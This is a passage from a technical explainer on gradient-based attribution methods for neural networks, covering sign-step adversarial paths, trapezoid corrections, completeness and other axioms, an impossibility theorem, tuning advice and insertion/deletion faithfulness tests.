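repeat T times:
    x_new = clip(x + eta * sign(g), 0, 1)
    g_new = gradient of the score at x_new
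    A = A + (g + g_new) / 2 * (x_new - x)
    x = x_new
    g = g_new
```

The rule needs only one extra gradient for the whole run, because each step starts where the last one ended. That is a third more work on a three-step path and 2 percent more on a fifty-step path. The pseudocode in MFABA's appendix computes this extra gradient, the last one on the path, from a function f and all the earlier ones from the loss L. This looks like a mistake, and anyone adapting the code should use the same function throughout.

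Here is the cosine example again at the same reach of 0.7, with a true rise of 0.1055:

| Step size | Steps | Simple sum | Error | Trapezoid sum | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.1185 | +12% | 0.1054 | −0.2% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.1120 | +6% | 0.1055 | −0.04% |
| 0.01 | 70 | 0.1068 | +1.2% | 0.1055 | −0.002% |

Seven steps with averaged gradients do better than seventy without. It would take about 500 simple steps to match them.

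### What kinks do to the correction

A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so a step that crosses no kink has no error under either rule. Suppose a step of size η in one dimension does cross a kink, at a fraction p of the way along, and the slope changes there from a to b. The errors are then

simple sum: (1 − p)(a − b)η

trapezoid: (½ − p)(a − b)η

The trapezoid error is at most half the change in slope times η, and its sign depends on where in the step the kink falls. Over many kinks these errors tend to cancel, whereas the simple sum's errors cancel only if the slope rises at some kinks and falls at others. But each trapezoid error is still proportional to η rather than η², so the large gains in the cosine table do not occur here.

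The trapezoid rule can be less accurate than the simple sum. On the saturating function from the first section, the simple sum is exact with four steps, but the trapezoid rule gives 0.75 instead of 1 because one of the points lands on the kink. With three steps, the simple sum is too high, while the trapezoid rule is exact because the kink falls in the middle of a step.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the gain on real networks. Their algorithm finds every kink along a straight line, so it can compute integrated gradients exactly, with one gradient per linear piece. They then counted how many evenly spaced points each rule needs to get within 5 percent of the exact attributions. The networks classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

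| Network | Linear pieces on the line | Points needed, simple sum | Points needed, trapezoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 points. The trapezoid rule saves 17 to 39 percent, which is worthwhile for one extra gradient. In every network, though, it was less accurate than the simple sum on some images.

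Sign steps probably cross more kinks than this. Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the line from an image to the same image after a sign step with a line in a random direction. In one set of tests, the sign direction had a median of 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients further along the sign direction by more than 250 percent on average, so using only the starting gradient to compute attributions for one large sign step would be very inaccurate on these networks. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input, so larger steps should work better on them.

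Even better rules exist for smooth models. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a network for graph data, such as molecules, entirely from polynomial operations. Along a straight line, the network's gradient is a polynomial of known degree, so four well-placed points give the exact integral for a three-layer network. This rule doesn't work as it stands on an adaptive path, because it requires placing points along the whole path in advance.

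### MFABA's error rates

Zhu and colleagues report how much the averaging helped on three classifiers. They define the error rate as the absolute value of the summed attributions divided by the true change in the loss. A perfect result would score 1 by that formula, but all their values are close to 0. Presumably they measured the gap between the sum and the true change as a fraction of the true change, and the printed formula is missing a subtraction.

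| Dataset | Classifier | Simple sum | Averaged gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 0.02058 | 0.01165 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.2613 | 0.01165 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.10221 | 0.04192 |

On this reading, the simple sum was off by 2 to 26 percent and the corrected one by 1 to 4 percent. But two different networks on two different datasets have the same value, 0.01165, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows. The 22-fold improvement on CIFAR-10 most needs checking. The CIFAR-100 row isn't affected. Averaging reduced the error there from 10 to 4 percent, a far smaller gain than in the cosine example, as expected for networks with many kinks.

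The table also shows that the simple sum did worse on CIFAR than on ImageNet, even though CIFAR images have only 3,072 dimensions. How sharply the loss bends along the path evidently mattered more than input dimension.

### Running past the maximum

Left running after its seventh step, the cosine path alternates between two points and nearly triples its credits without improving the score. One cycle of two steps is enough to see where the false credit comes from:

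| Move | Actual change in cosine | Simple credit | Trapezoid credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.3, 1.7) to (1.2, 1.8) | −0.0015 | 0.0006 | −0.0015 |
| (1.2, 1.8) to (1.3, 1.7) | +0.0015 | 0.0036 | +0.0015 |
| Whole cycle | 0 | 0.0042 | 0 |

At (1.3, 1.7) the gradient still points slightly uphill, so the loop adds a small gain, even though the step overshoots the peak and the cosine falls. On the way back the loop adds another gain, which is far too large. Fifty such cycles add 0.208.

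The error bound already accounts for this. After 107 steps, the reach ηT is 10.7, even though neither dimension has ended more than 0.7 from its start. The bound is then 0.24, and the actual excess is 0.22. Smaller steps reduce the excess but don't eliminate it. With a step size of 0.01, the path oscillates much closer to the peak, and a thousand wasted steps add about 0.02.

Averaging the gradients cancels the false credit completely here because the path retraces its steps. The return trip has the same two endpoints and the opposite displacement, so each dimension's credit on the way back exactly cancels its credit on the way out. This works only if the code keeps the signs of the credits. If it takes the absolute value at each step, false credit accumulates under either rule.

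The overrun is harder to spot in a real network because some dimensions start to oscillate while others are still making progress. False credit can therefore build up well before the score levels off. The trapezoid rule cancels only part of this false credit because the path doesn't retrace itself exactly. Comparing each dimension's net displacement with the total distance it has travelled shows which dimensions have been oscillating.

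### A correct sum can hide a wrong map

Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the sum against the score difference and adding steps if they differ. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because the errors of individual pixels can cancel in the sum. For example, if the true credits of two pixels are 0.6 and 0.4 and the loop returns 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is correct but the ranking is reversed.

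Sotoudeh and Thakur measured errors of this kind across the CIFAR-10 test set. For each image, they used enough points to make the sum match the score difference, then compared the attributions with the exact ones. The attributions were still off by an average of 25, 24 and 45 percent in the small, medium and large networks.

They also found that a result could be accurate by luck. Five points might give a very accurate result when four or six gave a very poor one, so they accepted a number of points only if the result stayed within 5 percent when they used up to five more.

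A better check compares whole maps. Hesse and colleagues compared integrated gradients at various step counts with a 300-step reference and settled on 128 steps for AlexNet, an early image classifier, on ImageNet. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) credits pathways through a network rather than pixels. With 1,012 images and a black baseline, its completeness error was below 1 percent at eight steps, the smallest number tested. At 64 steps, the overlap between its top-ranked pathways and those from a finer run was above 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

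The sum can also be inaccurate while each dimension's share of the credit is nearly right. In the cosine example, the simple sum at a step size of 0.1 is 12 percent too high, but it gives the first dimension 40 percent of the credit, close to the accurate figure of 41 percent. A poor sum may be acceptable for ranking pixels, but not for saying that one region accounts for 0.2 of a drop in similarity.

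### What IG2's settings show

Zhuo and Ge saw a trade-off when they varied the step size in IG2. Small steps gave cleaner maps that covered only part of the object, and large steps gave fuller maps with more noise. They call the fuller maps "complete", by which they mean that the maps cover more of the object, not that the credits add up to the change in score. They explain the trade-off by saying that a path with little total movement concentrates on the few most important features.

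That explanation is about how far the path goes, since larger steps also take it further unless there are fewer of them. It may not hold for sign steps, which can't concentrate the change on a few pixels.

Zhuo and Ge give each step a fixed total length and chose quite different settings for each dataset:

| Dataset | Range of input values | Length of each step | Steps | Total length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
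| ImageNet photographs | 0 to 255 | 1,024 | 500 | 512,000 |
| TREC questions | −1.156 to 1.094 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wafer maps | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 40 |

A step of 1,024 moves a typical value in the photographs by about two of its 255 levels, because each photograph has 268,203 values. That is 0.8 percent of the range, comparable to a sign step of 0.008. On the wafer maps, a typical value moves by 0.02 percent of the range. Relative to the range, the two step sizes differ by a factor of nearly 40, so a setting that works on one dataset is not a safe default for another.

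The ImageNet path is almost four times as long as the distance from an all-black to an all-white image, so it must double back or leave the valid pixel range well before the end.

IG2 can probably use such a long path because it chooses its steps with one function and computes credits from another. When the path oscillates around the closest match to the reference, the class score's gradient may stay about the same while the displacement reverses, in which case the credits largely cancel. In the plain sign-step loop, the gradient and the displacement reverse together, so the credits never cancel.

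### A tuning procedure

1. Choose the reach first. Run one coarse path with the chosen stopping rule, for example with steps of 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and note how far it went and what score it reached. Keep ηT at that value while tuning, and restore the stopping rule afterwards.

2. Record the score at every step. Software computes it on the way to the gradient, so this costs nothing except at the endpoint. Compare each step's credits with the actual change in score, and don't rely on the first step alone. In the cosine example, the simple credits are 5 percent too high on the first step and 79 percent too high on the seventh.

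3. Halve η and double T. Compare the new sum with the new score change, because finer steps may follow a slightly different path to a different endpoint. Then compare the two maps, for instance by the overlap between their top 10 percent of pixels.

4. Repeat until both the sum and the ranking have settled, and to rule out a lucky guess, require this for two halvings in a row. A completeness error below 5 percent and an overlap above 0.9 are reasonable targets for most purposes. Runs of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps take 150 gradients in all, less than twice the cost of the last run.

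5. Tune on a sample of inputs and use the resulting settings for the rest. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend calibrating on a test set before deployment in much the same way. Some inputs will need more steps than the sample suggested, so it is worth saving the completeness error with every map.

The most useful picture for finding faults is a plot of two curves against the step number, the change in score since the start and the running total of the credits. With good settings the curves lie on top of each other. When they don't, the way they separate usually points to the cause:

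| What the plot shows | Likely cause | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The curves drift apart, and halving η halves the gap | Steps too large for the curvature | Average the gradients or use smaller steps |
| The score levels off while the total keeps rising | Overrun | Go back to the best score and discard later credits |
| The total jumps away from the score at one step | A sharp kink or a sudden change in slope | Split that step into smaller ones |
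| The gap stays the same when η is halved | Credits that ignore clipping, or a path zigzagging along a kink | Use the actual displacement and average the gradients |
| The total mirrors the score with the opposite sign | A minus sign in the wrong place | Check the direction of the path |
| Both curves stay flat from the start | A saturated score, or steps lost to rounding | Explain the logit instead, or use a more precise number format |

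Rounding can cancel small steps. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with low precision. In that format, adding 0.001 to a pixel value between 0.5 and 1 leaves the value unchanged, so the loop can run for hundreds of steps without moving those pixels. Storing the input and the running total in 32-bit numbers avoids this, although the model may still round its input.

Sometimes the sum settles but the ranking keeps changing each time η is halved. This is probably because changing η creates small differences early on that send the path through different regions. More steps won't necessarily help in that case. One remedy is to save the endpoint from one run and compute integrated gradients along the straight line between it and the input. The route is then fixed, so adding points only makes the estimate of the same integral more accurate.

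## What completeness and the other axioms guarantee

Completeness is one of several *axioms*, properties that an attribution method should have for every score and every input. Papers on path methods often cite them as a reason to trust the resulting maps. In ABE, Zhu and colleagues even write that "any update method can satisfy the attribution axioms". This is only partly true for sign steps. Completeness holds under certain conditions, linearity fails, and some of the other axioms hold only because the endpoint replaces a chosen baseline.

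### The proof in ABE

The proof treats the first-order approximation for one step as an equality:

f(xₜ) = f(xₜ₋₁) + Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ

Adding up these equations makes the intermediate scores cancel and leaves the completeness formula. But each step also has a remainder ρₜ, so the correct result is

f(x_T) − f(x₀) = Σᵢ Aᵢ + Σₜ ρₜ

Small steps make the total remainder negligible if the score is smooth, but if the score has a kink, the remainder can stay large however small the steps are, as it does on IG2's zigzag path for max(x₁, x₂ − 1).

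The original statement of completeness by Sundararajan and colleagues has a related gap, because it requires the score to be differentiable at almost every point of the input space, but a path can run entirely through points where it isn't. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that Lerma and Lucas proved the statement false in general. The corrected version, for scores with kinks, limits how steep the score can be and requires a gradient at almost every point of the path. The zigzag path stays close to the line x₁ = x₂ − 1, where the maximum has no gradient.

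ABE's proof is also about the model's output f, but its algorithm multiplies each step by the gradient of a loss, so the credits add up to a change in the loss.

### "Local" completeness

ABE's table of methods marks integrated gradients, BIG, MFABA and AttEXplore as complete. It does not mark AGI, LA (which limits each dimension's movement in proportion to its value) or ISA (which alternates gradient ascent and descent) as complete. Zhu and colleagues say these three satisfy completeness only "locally, rather than globally", but do not define either word.

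Presumably, global completeness means that the credits sum to the difference in score from a baseline fixed in advance, and local completeness means that they sum to the difference from wherever the path ends. But then BIG, MFABA and AttEXplore also belong in the local group, because their baselines also come from an attack on the model.

The ticks in such a table are therefore less useful than the scores at the two ends of the path. For instance, a path that lowers a similarity from 0.8 to 0.3 leaves the remaining 0.3 unexplained.

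### Many maps have the right sum

Completeness gives one equation for the 150,528 unknown credits in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Giving the entire change in score to the top left pixel would satisfy it, as would giving every pixel an equal share.

Computing the credits along a path rules out such arbitrary maps but still leaves a lot of freedom, as with the import bill. Here are five routes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) for the score f = x₁·x₂:

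| Route | Credit, x₁ | Credit, x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Along the curve x₂ = x₁³ | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| x₁ up to 2, then x₂ up to 1, then x₁ back to 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

When x₁ moves first, its slope equals x₂, which is still 0, so x₁ receives no credit. By the time x₂ moves, x₁ is already 1, so x₂ receives all the credit. The last route overshoots and comes back, and a longer detour could make the two credits arbitrarily large, with opposite signs. On a plain sign path, the credits all have the same sign, so none can exceed the total. Completeness doesn't constrain the split any further.

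### Sensitivity

Sundararajan and colleagues define sensitivity in two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one dimension and have different scores, that dimension must get nonzero credit. A dimension that the score does not depend on must get zero credit.

ABE derives sensitivity from completeness, but its formula for sensitivity omits the words "in a single dimension". As written, the formula requires a nonzero credit for every dimension that differs whenever the scores differ. Integrated gradients would fail this requirement for f = x₁ if x₂ also changed, because x₂ correctly gets zero credit. When several dimensions differ, completeness guarantees only that at least one of them gets a nonzero credit, as Sarpong and Commey note.

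Plain sign steps satisfy both parts of the axiom because a dimension moves only when its slope is nonzero. Every dimension that has moved therefore has positive credit, and a dimension with no effect never moves, so it gets no credit.

This guarantee is weak, though, because it compares the input with the endpoint. On the flat part of the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the path never moves, so the endpoint is the input. Their scores are equal and the axiom holds, even though the sign path misses the rise from 0, just as a plain gradient does.

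### Implementation invariance and symmetry

*Implementation invariance* means that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Plain sign steps satisfy it in principle, because the steps and the credits depend only on the function's gradients.

Software can break implementation invariance at a kink. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, but at x = 0 software computes a slope of 0 for the first expression and 1 for the second. If a pixel starts at black (x = 0), the sign path moves only in the second network, so the pixel gets attribution only there. Exact zeros should be rare in a large network, but rounding can also flip the sign of a tiny slope. Integrated gradients are less affected because one wrong slope does not change their path.

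Sarpong and Commey warn that the axiom fails if the path depends on how the model is parametrised. IG2 is an example, because its path follows the distance between hidden representations. Doubling one hidden unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the class score unchanged but changes that distance, and therefore the path.

*Symmetry* requires two dimensions to get equal credit if the score treats them interchangeably and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues present the straight line as the only path with this property. Sign-step paths also have it, because the two dimensions start with equal slopes, move together and receive equal credit at every step. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns paths fixed without reference to the score. Using random copies of the input, as in AttEXplore, can break the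 symmetry in a single run.

Sarpong and Commey write that Guided IG loses symmetry because its path depends on the gradient, but a sign-step path also depends on the gradient and preserves symmetry. A more likely cause is that Guided IG may have to choose which of two equally sensitive dimensions to move first. For x₁·x₂, that choice determines which dimension receives all the attribution.

If averaging over several paths is allowed, more than one method satisfies the full set of axioms. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit. Averaging over the two orders in which the dimensions can change gives x₁ and x₂ half each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

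### Linearity

Linearity requires that if a score is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Sign steps violate this even when every credit is exact. Let R = ηT be the reach of the path, and take the scores x₁ and −3x₁:

| Score | Movement of x₁ on its own path | Credit on its own path | Credit on the sum's path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | +R | R | −R |
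| −3x₁ | −R | 3R | 3R |
| Their sum, −2x₁ | −R | 2R | 2R |

The separate credits add up to 4R, but attributing the sum gives only 2R. Each run satisfies completeness, but the runs go to different endpoints, so they explain different changes. The credits do add up on one shared path, as in the last column. Anyone splitting a combined score into parts, such as the similarities to two captions, should therefore compute one path and attribute each part along it.

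Guided IG also fails linearity, even though its path has fixed endpoints, so Sarpong and Commey's table entry marking it as linear looks like a mistake. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) one dimension at a time, it gives the score x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁ credits of (1.1, 0) and the score 0.1x₂ − 0.1x₁ credits of (−0.1, 0.1). Linearity requires the sum of these scores, x₁x₂ + 0.1x₂, to get (1, 0.1), but it gets (0, 1.1), because adding the second score changes the slopes slightly and reverses the order in which the two dimensions move.

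### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone can use an attribution to learn how the score changes near the input as one feature varies. They consider two practical versions. In *recourse*, a loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower some feature to improve the model's output. In the search for *spurious features*, an auditor wants to know whether the output responds to something that shouldn't affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

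Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls with the feature. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models where it rises, and q the lowest over all those where it falls. For any complete and linear method, the theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves ½ + ½ = 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does.

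A one-dimensional example shows why this result is true. Let the baseline be 0, the input 1 and the neighbourhood the range from 0.8 to 1.2. In that range, model A equals x − 1 and model B equals 1 − x, so A rises and B falls, and both are 0 at the input. Between the baseline and the neighbourhood, each model is a straight line starting from a score of 0. Completeness requires both attributions to equal f(1) − f(0) = 0, so a user who sees only the attribution can't tell whether the model rises or falls near the input. The general proof likewise adjusts the slope outside the neighbourhood to give the attribution any chosen value.

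This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They found the true answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a complete and linear method from game theory, were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments.

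Integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem shows what they cannot reveal as a result. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Do sign-step methods escape it?

Zhu and colleagues argue that they do. They write that methods based on adversarial attacks are not linear and that this "demonstrates that attribution methods will perform better than random selection".

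The first problem is what "linear" means. The theorem requires that when a score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. This is weaker than the full axiom, which fails for x₁ and −3x₁, and it matches ABE's formal definition. A fixed number of fixed-size sign steps on the raw score meets this condition, because the slope of such a sum in each dimension depends only on that dimension's value. Normalised steps don't meet it, because each dimension's movement also depends on the other slopes. Paths that stop when the label changes don't meet it either.

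Sign-step methods lack completeness relative to a baseline fixed in advance, so the theorem does not apply to them, though not for the reason given in ABE. The theorem does apply to Guided IG, which takes an adaptive route and violates the full linearity axiom, because Guided IG keeps a fixed baseline and, for a sum of separate functions, the route does not change the credits. An adaptive route is therefore not enough to put a method outside the theorem.

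Being outside a theorem's conditions also doesn't prove the opposite of its conclusion. For plain sign-step credits, the same conclusion follows from two pairs of scores, here with a reach of 0.2 and very small steps:

| Question | Score with the answer yes | Score with the answer no | Credits in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does raising x₁ raise the score? | x₁ | −x₁ | 0.2 |
| At (1, 0), does changing x₁ alone affect the score? | 0.1x₁ + 1.1x₂ | x₁·x₂ | 0.02 and 0.22 |

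Within each pair the credits are identical, so no rule based on them can be right about both scores, and p + q is again at most 1. Saving each dimension's net displacement separates the first pair, because x₁ goes up in one case and down in the other. It doesn't help with the second pair, where both dimensions go up for both scores.

The plain gradient does separate the second pair, since the slope with respect to x₁ at (1, 0) is 0.1 for one score and 0 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always sufficient to answer this kind of question if the change is small enough. The later steps of the path mix that information with slopes from points where x₂ has already changed.

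Their experiments also weaken ABE's argument. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) or LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input). On tabular data these methods sometimes did much better than guessing, but on images they were as close to random as the complete and linear methods. The experiments did not include sign-step methods, so whether those do better on real images is an open question that axioms can't settle.

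Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly instead. In their example with ten watermark pixels, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a dependence of the specified size with over 90 percent probability and no false alarms.

### Axioms given up on purpose

Some recent methods deliberately drop an axiom. Path-sampled integrated gradients, by Kamalov and colleagues, gives up completeness in its usual form. The method picks baselines at random along the straight line and averages the attributions. With uniform sampling, this weights each gradient by how far along the line it lies. The credits sum to the score at the input minus the average score along the line. For the score x₁·x₂, with the line running from (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), each dimension gets 1/3 instead of the 1/2 it gets from ordinary integrated gradients, and the total is 2/3.

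In return, Kamalov and colleagues show that the variance caused by gradient noise falls to a third, but the credits shrink as well. For a linear score, the credits halve, but the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58 percent of its original value, so the noise is about 15 percent larger relative to the credits. For x₁·x₂, it is about 13 percent smaller. The method reduces noise relative to the credits only when most of the change in score happens near the input.

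*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) drops the rule that a feature the model doesn't use gets no credit. The paper deals with gene activity, where one gene can regulate another, and its method is meant to credit the regulator even if the model uses only the target. Suppose the score is 2x₂, and x₂ equals x₁ plus a remainder. If x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1.5, integrated gradients give all 3 units to x₂, while the causal method gives 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The causal attributions depend on an assumed causal graph as well as the model, so an auditor who wants to know which features the model itself uses should not use this method.

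The method keeps linearity and implementation invariance as long as the causal graph and the modelled dependencies stay the same, because its path does not depend on the model being explained, whereas a sign-step path does. Michiels and colleagues report a completeness error of 0.14 to 0.20 percent on synthetic data with 100 steps, and they do not rescale the credits to force the right sum. They divide the total error over all samples by the total change in score, because a percentage for one sample becomes meaningless when its score hardly changes. Users of sign-step methods could also report their error this way and leave the credits unscaled.

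A replacement for completeness also needs checking. In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) add up credits along all the shortest paths between two nodes of a network. They prove "path-wise" completeness, meaning that the total is the score difference summed over those paths. But their formula also divides each path's credits by its length, and the proof omits this division. With two paths of length four, the total would be half the score difference, whereas the proof gives twice the difference. The steps also jump from node to node, so they can't be made smaller to remove the remaining error.

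### What to report

Since the axioms leave so much open, a reader needs to know which choices produced a map. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for this purpose, which they offer as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. Applied to a sign-step attribution, it comes to roughly this:

| Item | What to state for a sign-step attribution |
| --- | --- |
| Model and score | The model, and whether the score is a cosine, logit, probability or loss |
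| Features and display | Pixels, patches or words; whether the map shows signed, absolute, clipped or smoothed credits |
| Baseline | The endpoint, its score and its label |
| Meaning of absence | That features move to the endpoint's values and are not removed |
| Path | The function it follows, the update rule, the step size, the number of steps and the stopping rule |
| Axioms | Completeness only between the two ends reached; no linearity |
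| Approximation | The completeness error, and the random seeds if the method uses noise |
| Sanity check | Whether the map changes when the model's weights are replaced with random ones |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| Known failures | For example saturation, hidden opposing evidence or differing units |

The checklist has no separate entry for each dimension's net displacement, so sign-step users should add one.

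## Testing whether the attributions are faithful

An attribution is *faithful* if it reflects what the model uses. The loop doesn't guarantee this, so a map can pass the completeness check and still rank the wrong pixels highest. Tests of faithfulness change the input, the model or the data and compare the result with the map. The tests below start with the easiest to run and end with those that need new data or human labels.

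### Controls first

A faithfulness score means little without a baseline. In *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, Henry, Ruget and colleagues revealed a ladybird photograph to a classifier pixel by pixel. The classifier's confidence, averaged over the whole process, was 0.42 when the pixels appeared in random order and 0.93 when they appeared in the order given by SIGMA, the researchers' own path method. A score of 0.5 on this photograph would therefore be barely better than chance.

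The minimum control is a random ranking of the pixels, with the score averaged over several draws. But random rankings scatter pixels evenly, whereas most attribution maps form clumps, and clumping alone can change the score. A map computed for a different photograph is a stricter control, because it has a similar texture but no information about the photograph being tested.

The other essential control is the plain gradient map, which is the absolute gradient at the input. It gives the same ranking as a sign path with T = 1, because one sign step gives each dimension a credit of η|gᵢ|. A longer path's contribution is the amount by which its score exceeds this control's. AttEXplore also averages gradients over altered copies of the image, so its control should average over the same number of altered copies without taking any steps.

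Taking the absolute value of the gradient matters because sign-step credits are sums of absolute slopes, and comparing them with a signed gradient map makes the path look more useful than it is. If half of a dog's pixels have a slope of 0.5 and the other half have a slope of −0.5, the model is equally sensitive to all of them, but a signed ranking puts half of them first and the other half last.

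For other purposes, the sign of an attribution is useful. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) describe keeping only absolute values as common practice and object that this discards the sign. If a feature is the volume of the hippocampus, a doctor wants to know whether a larger volume points towards health or Alzheimer's disease.

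### Insertion and deletion

These tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, turn the map into a ranking and measure the model's score s as features appear or disappear:

insertion score = average over k of s(only the top k features)

deletion score = average over k of s(all but the top k features)

Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and should raise the score quickly, so higher is better. Deletion starts from the real image and should lower the score quickly, so lower is better. In practice, k increases by a few percent of the pixels at a time, because running one forward pass per pixel would take too long.

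The insertion and deletion scores can disagree for good reasons. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and either one is enough for a full match with the caption "a dog". A map that ranks one dog first and the other last does very well on insertion, because the first dog alone restores the whole match score. It does badly on deletion, because the first dog isn't necessary for the match, so the match score stays high until the other dog is removed too.

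*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that this kind of conflict is general. It compares sufficiency (how little the score falls when only the selected features remain), comprehensiveness (how much it falls without them) and infidelity (described below). Any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The paper argues that the explanation's use has to justify the choice of criterion, and works through the example of the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. For a photograph and its caption, insertion suits someone who wants to know what evidence is enough for the match, and deletion suits someone who wants to know what to hide.

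If the insertion and deletion tests use the same replacement for missing features, deleting from the top of a ranking produces the same images as inserting from the bottom. A ranking's deletion score then equals the insertion score of the reversed ranking, and for a random ranking the two scores are equal on average. An insertion score well below the deletion score therefore suggests a sign error.

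### ABE's comparison on images

In ABE, Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on ImageNet with five classifiers. Here are the results for a convolutional network and a transformer:

| Method | Inception-v3: insertion | Inception-v3: deletion | MaxViT-T: insertion | MaxViT-T: deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient map | 0.533 | 0.063 | 0.490 | 0.196 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.389 | 0.033 | 0.642 | 0.140 |
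| Grad-CAM | 0.576 | 0.166 | 0.744 | 0.332 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.321 | 0.043 | 0.542 | 0.188 |
| Guided IG | 0.319 | 0.034 | 0.545 | 0.139 |
| BIG | 0.484 | 0.054 | 0.568 | 0.187 |
| MFABA | 0.539 | 0.064 | 0.441 | 0.358 |
| AGI | 0.572 | 0.058 | 0.645 | 0.198 |
| AttEXplore | 0.619 | 0.044 | 0.616 | 0.158 |
| LA | 0.646 | 0.068 | 0.705 | 0.209 |
| ISA | 0.723 | 0.067 | 0.738 | 0.250 |

Iterative search attribution (ISA) has the highest insertion score on Inception-v3. It compares features in rounds, using gradient ascent and descent, and is designed to find more important features in later rounds. Because the insertion test uses only the order of the features, a method built to sort them should do well on it.

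Zhu and colleagues write that methods like ISA and AttEXplore achieve "higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores". For ISA, only the claim about insertion holds. On Inception-v3, integrated gradients have a deletion score of 0.043, compared with 0.067 for ISA and 0.064 for MFABA. SmoothGrad has the lowest deletion score, 0.033, but its insertion score is far below the plain gradient's.

All these deletion scores except Grad-CAM's are below 0.07, so the class probability collapses almost as soon as pixels are deleted. Deleting scattered pixels covers the image with noise, and networks react strongly to noise whether or not those pixels showed the object. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late layer and highlights whole regions, so it does well on insertion but worst on deletion. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) treats insertion as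 the main measure because a network's sensitivity to adversarial changes can similarly make deletion misleading.

But insertion has its own bias. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how the replacement for missing pixels affects these tests. It points out that the insertion test starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, so the maps that score best are those that make the image look familiar again in the fewest steps. A solid patch of dog probably does this sooner than the same number of pixels scattered over the dog.

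### How much of the gain comes from the path

ABE's plain gradient map scores 0.533 on Inception-v3, almost the same as MFABA. In the original MFABA paper, Zhu and colleagues had given the plain gradient only 0.279. The same jump appears on the other two classifiers that both papers tested:

| Insertion score | Plain gradient, MFABA paper | Plain gradient, ABE | MFABA, MFABA paper | MFABA, ABE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
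| Inception-v3 | 0.279 | 0.533 | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.144 | 0.315 | 0.321 | 0.320 |
| VGG16 | 0.102 | 0.270 | 0.281 | 0.279 |

The scores for integrated gradients and BIG also agree between the papers to within 0.002. A change in the images or the insertion procedure would have changed those scores too, so the cause is probably in the code for the plain gradient. The obvious candidate is that the earlier paper used a signed ranking and ABE used an absolute one. This fits the size of the jump, but neither paper states which ranking it used.

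Anyone rerunning the comparison can tell whether the map is signed by looking for an absolute value in the function that returns it, or by checking the map for negative numbers. The loss function also needs checking, because ABE's example code computes attributions for a loss equal to minus the class's logit. A signed gradient of that loss would rank the pixels in reverse order unless the software flips the sign.

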